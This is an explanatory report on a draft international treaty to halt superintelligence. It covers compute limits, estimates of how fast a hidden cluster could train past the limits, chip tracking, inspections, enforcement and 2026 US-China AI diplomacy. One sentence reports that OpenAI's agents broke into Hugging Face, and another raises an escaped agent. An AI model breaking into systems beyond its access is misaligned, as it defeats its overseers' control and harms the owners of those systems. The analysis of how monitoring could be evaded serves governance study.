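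Resilience is least useful against the danger that Sanders and Casar want to prevent. A society can recover from a blackout or contain an outbreak, but no backup system would help much against an AI that could outthink the society's defenders.

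## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and how it could be checked

An act of Congress could slow American companies, but foreign companies could keep going. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, the low end of Amodei's range. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A government that saw its lead shrinking might also end its pause early, even if its companies' models were no safer.

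Scher and colleagues therefore drafted a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which takes one of the most pessimistic positions in the debate. In a 2025 book, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues call preventing superintelligence until the catastrophic risks are under control "the only acceptable solution", and think the halt might have to last decades. Their draft is useful even to people who find this too pessimistic, because any lasting international limit on AI would need a way to check that countries were complying.

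### What the draft would ban

The draft defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman abilities that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits compute instead:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
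| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a registered, monitored facility |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100s.

The ban starts at a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's strictest duties and a hundredth of California's threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the treaty would have forbidden. By mid-2025, developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need more study.

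A developer that wanted to train a model in the monitored range would have to show inspectors its code and data, use only approved methods, and get written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

Better methods could make models more capable without extra compute, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover improved training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across scattered sites, and advances in AI chips. Countries would have to stop people from publishing or teaching prohibited research. In the United States, this ban would face the constitutional presumption against stopping speech before it happens.

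The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods work, but the treaty's text does not include these conditions.

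### How long cheating would take

The limit of 16 H100s is meant to make a secret training run impractically slow. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater would use 8-bit numbers and keep the chips busy half the time, so each chip would deliver about 989 trillion operations a second. The largest unregistered cluster would then need:

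16 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.32 × 10^7 seconds, or 731 days

Now suppose that researchers make training ten times more efficient, so that 10^23 FLOP produces a model as good as 10^24 FLOP did before:

10^23 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.32 × 10^6 seconds, or 73 days

The cheater would still need two years to break the 10^24 limit, but could train an equally capable model in ten weeks without breaking it. Faster chips would not cause this problem, since the draft counts them as more H100s. To restore the two-year delay by shrinking clusters alone, the council would have to lower the limit from 16 H100s to 1.6.

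Even without gains in efficiency, the same cluster could reach the limit on further training of an existing model in 73 days. Linking ten such clusters over the internet would also cut the two years to 73 days, if the connections did not slow the work. The draft forbids linking clusters this way, but violations would be hard to detect.

Governments could not find every cluster at once, so Scher and colleagues would start with the largest:

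| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to an equally capable model after a tenfold gain | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 28 hours | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 12 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 731 days | 73 days | Year 2 |

This schedule is just fast enough, except for the very largest clusters, which are hard to hide. Inspectors would register a cluster of 1,000 chips on day 10, two days before it could reach the limit. If efficiency rose tenfold, they would arrive more than a week too late. The treaty's text gives countries only 120 days to register everything, which conflicts with its drafters' estimate of two years for the smallest clusters.

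### Finding the chips and watching them

Investigators would first have to find the chips that already exist. Owners would have to report their clusters, and investigators would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Large sites are easy to spot from satellites because they need so much power and cooling. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100s draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car, so investigators would have to rely on records, interviews and informants to find clusters that small.

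Smuggling makes the search harder. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. If someone split 100,000 of them into clusters of 16, there would be 6,250 clusters to find.

The next step is tracking new chips from the factory to a registered data center. This is easier because few companies can make the most advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. But China is developing its own supply chain, and Taiwan's disputed status would complicate a treaty with China. One precedent is nuclear inspection, which Taiwan accepts under a separate international arrangement although it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

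Inspectors would then have to tell training from inference, since the treaty lets people keep using existing models. With 2025 methods, chips that are training a model exchange much more data than chips that are only running one, so inspectors could limit the connections between chips. They could also measure the chips' power use, or rerun a sample of the work to check that the owner had described it honestly. The distinction is becoming less clear because models that learn by trial and error spend much of their training producing answers, which is inference. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

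Finally, inspectors would work at registered sites and could visit suspicious ones. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision, and could face up to 20 such visits a year. But the council would have to approve each visit unanimously, so the United States or China could veto a visit to its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much better rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A veto would at least arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep using their own spies and satellites.

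Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, graded how ready each method is. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that the method needs significant work, and "low" that it lacks even a working prototype:

| Task | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find chips | Tracking shipments; inspecting data centers | Moving chips into registered data centers | Chips that report their own location |
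| Track production | Spotting new factories; confirming that one has shut down | Inspecting working factories; controlling equipment and materials | Checking that new chips contain monitoring features |
| Control how people use chips | Monitoring or limiting a whole data center | Chips that can only do inference | Monitoring through chips or software |
| Check research | Tracking researchers; protecting whistleblowers | Defining and banning dangerous research; monitoring researchers | AI systems that audit developers |

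The authors call these grades preliminary, and all three helped write the draft treaty, so the grades are not an independent check on it. The grades also don't measure whether a government would accept a method. Still, the pattern is plausible, because governments could start now with people, paperwork and control of whole buildings, while the chips that would make inspection less intrusive do not exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years to develop.

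### Punishing violations

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would let members sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or bomb its data centers. They could do this in countries outside the treaty too, and members would promise not to retaliate.

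The authors argue that stating this openly would deter cheating and allow the treaty to set limits on the use of force. The threat could work against a small country, but it is much less believable between the United States and China, because an attack by one on the other's data centers could start a nuclear war. Either country could also veto a council ruling that its own attack was unjustified.

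A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A country planning to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply with these terms. If it expelled the inspectors, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days at a data center with 100,000 H100s. One suggested safeguard is for American and Chinese officials to install switches in each other's data centers that could permanently disable the chips.

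### The closing window

A treaty like this would become harder to enforce the longer governments waited. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sorts the ways they could lose the option to halt AI into four groups and judges how reversible each development would be:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Owners learning to fool the monitoring |
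| Training limits | More efficient training; new types of AI, or models that gain dangerous abilities from longer inference | Training across scattered sites; failed restrictions on research | |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI; shifts in world power | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

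Every development in the third group is almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer also makes many copies of a model while training it, so even an honest company could not prove to a rival country that it had deleted them all. The Federal Trade Commission had the same problem with Everalbum's face-recognition models, but a single missed copy of a frontier model could be catastrophic.

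Barnett argues that governments may pass a point of no return without noticing. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model is good enough at AI research to help create a catastrophically dangerous successor. Each new shipment of chips or more efficient method could make a halt a little harder, until it is no longer practical.

The argument is a good reason to take modest steps early, even for governments facing the evidence dilemma. Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China. None of these steps would stop anyone from developing AI. The argument is a weaker reason for an immediate halt, because someone could make the same argument at any time, however small the danger.

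It may already be too late to rely on monitoring training alone. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a more harmful one. Scher and colleagues focused their draft on training because they thought the models that existed then were not obviously capable of this. METR's November study of Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up AI research considerably. If models like Anthropic's now meet Barnett's definition, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well, possibly on clusters too small to require registration.

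### What governments have written down, and what they have only said

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign their treaty, so they sketch a gradual path to it:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, promise not to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and warn each other before major training runs.
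3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The treaty takes effect.

Two further stages would follow, one for solving the safety problems and one for building superintelligence safely.

In 2026 the two countries took a small step toward the second stage. On September 26, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The United States also announced a dialogue on AI, Axios reported. The channel could keep one country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. But officials can only report incidents they know about, and in July OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

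Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, with vaguer results. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump gave no details of the guardrails. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in the city that day, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address AI's dangers together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

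The most specific promise was only spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing every target to approving a list of targets once a month. A spoken promise can still be a start, but nobody can show that a country has broken it until its terms are defined.

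Britain wants to bring in more countries. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker an agreement called the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for incident reporting, independent safety checks and the ability for people to intervene in AI systems. On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

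The compact was still a proposal in early December. None of its announced aims limits training, so they resemble California's disclosure rules and the four layers of control in the White House accord more than a halt. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China to take part. Trump's opposition to global regulation makes a binding version unlikely, though he might accept a voluntary one, as he did with the companies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. If the talks are slow, British companies could go without such a law for years.

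The two largest powers are moving away from the draft treaty's approach to chips. The treaty would normally allow members to sell each other AI chips, because inspectors would monitor how buyers used them. But BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on chip sales to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the dispute over chips as unresolved. Access to American chips might be one of the few things valuable enough to persuade China to accept inspections, but the United States would have to trust those inspections before giving up its controls.

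### Would it work, and what would it cost?

A country could sign the treaty and train a model in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union also deeply distrusted each other, yet they signed the START I treaty in 1991 and carried out hundreds of inspections of nuclear weapons sites in the treaty's first few years. Inspections matter because countries can break their promises. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program after joining a 1972 treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections.

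The comparison works better for data centers than for research. In 1963 the nuclear powers banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which were hard to detect. A few researchers looking for a better training method on ordinary computers would be even harder to detect. To find such work, the draft relies on interviews, informants and the small number of experts, perhaps 5,000 at the leading companies. These methods might expose a large project, but a small one could easily escape notice.

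Foreign inspectors might steal trade secrets or learn about military systems. Arms control offers some reassurance. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a missile factory, but could not enter the factory. Today the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras to monitor nuclear sites. But checking a training run could mean reading a company's code, whereas inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build one. The draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive military sites, although a rival would most expect cheating there.

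**Lost benefits.** People could keep using existing models, and the draft encourages AI for specific purposes such as finding new drugs. But general-purpose models also help scientists, and they would improve very little while the treaty lasted. These losses would grow every year, and supporters would be unable to show that the treaty had prevented a disaster. Defenders of the recombinant DNA moratorium had the same difficulty.

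The treaty would concentrate power in two governments, which would decide which AI everyone else could build and could deny chips to countries that refused to join. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That is a fair point, but control by two governments would be only a modest improvement for the rest of the world. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, since it lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons, and 191 countries have joined it. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left. That is a respectable record for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues believe a single failure with superintelligence could kill everyone.

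Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of between three and 60 each year. A tenfold gain takes about two years at the slowest rate and less than seven months at the fastest. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model matches the previous best on broad tests with less compute. This would keep the legal limit up to date, but it would not stop someone with a small, unregistered cluster. If progress continued, one home computer might eventually be enough, and Barnett, Scher and Abecassis gave the monitoring of consumer computers their lowest grade.

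The treaty's survival therefore depends on its research restrictions, which are the hardest part to check. If these restrictions slowed efficiency gains from threefold a year to 10 percent a year, the next tenfold gain would take about 24 years instead of two. Nobody has tried to slow a field this much when so many people already know how to work in it.
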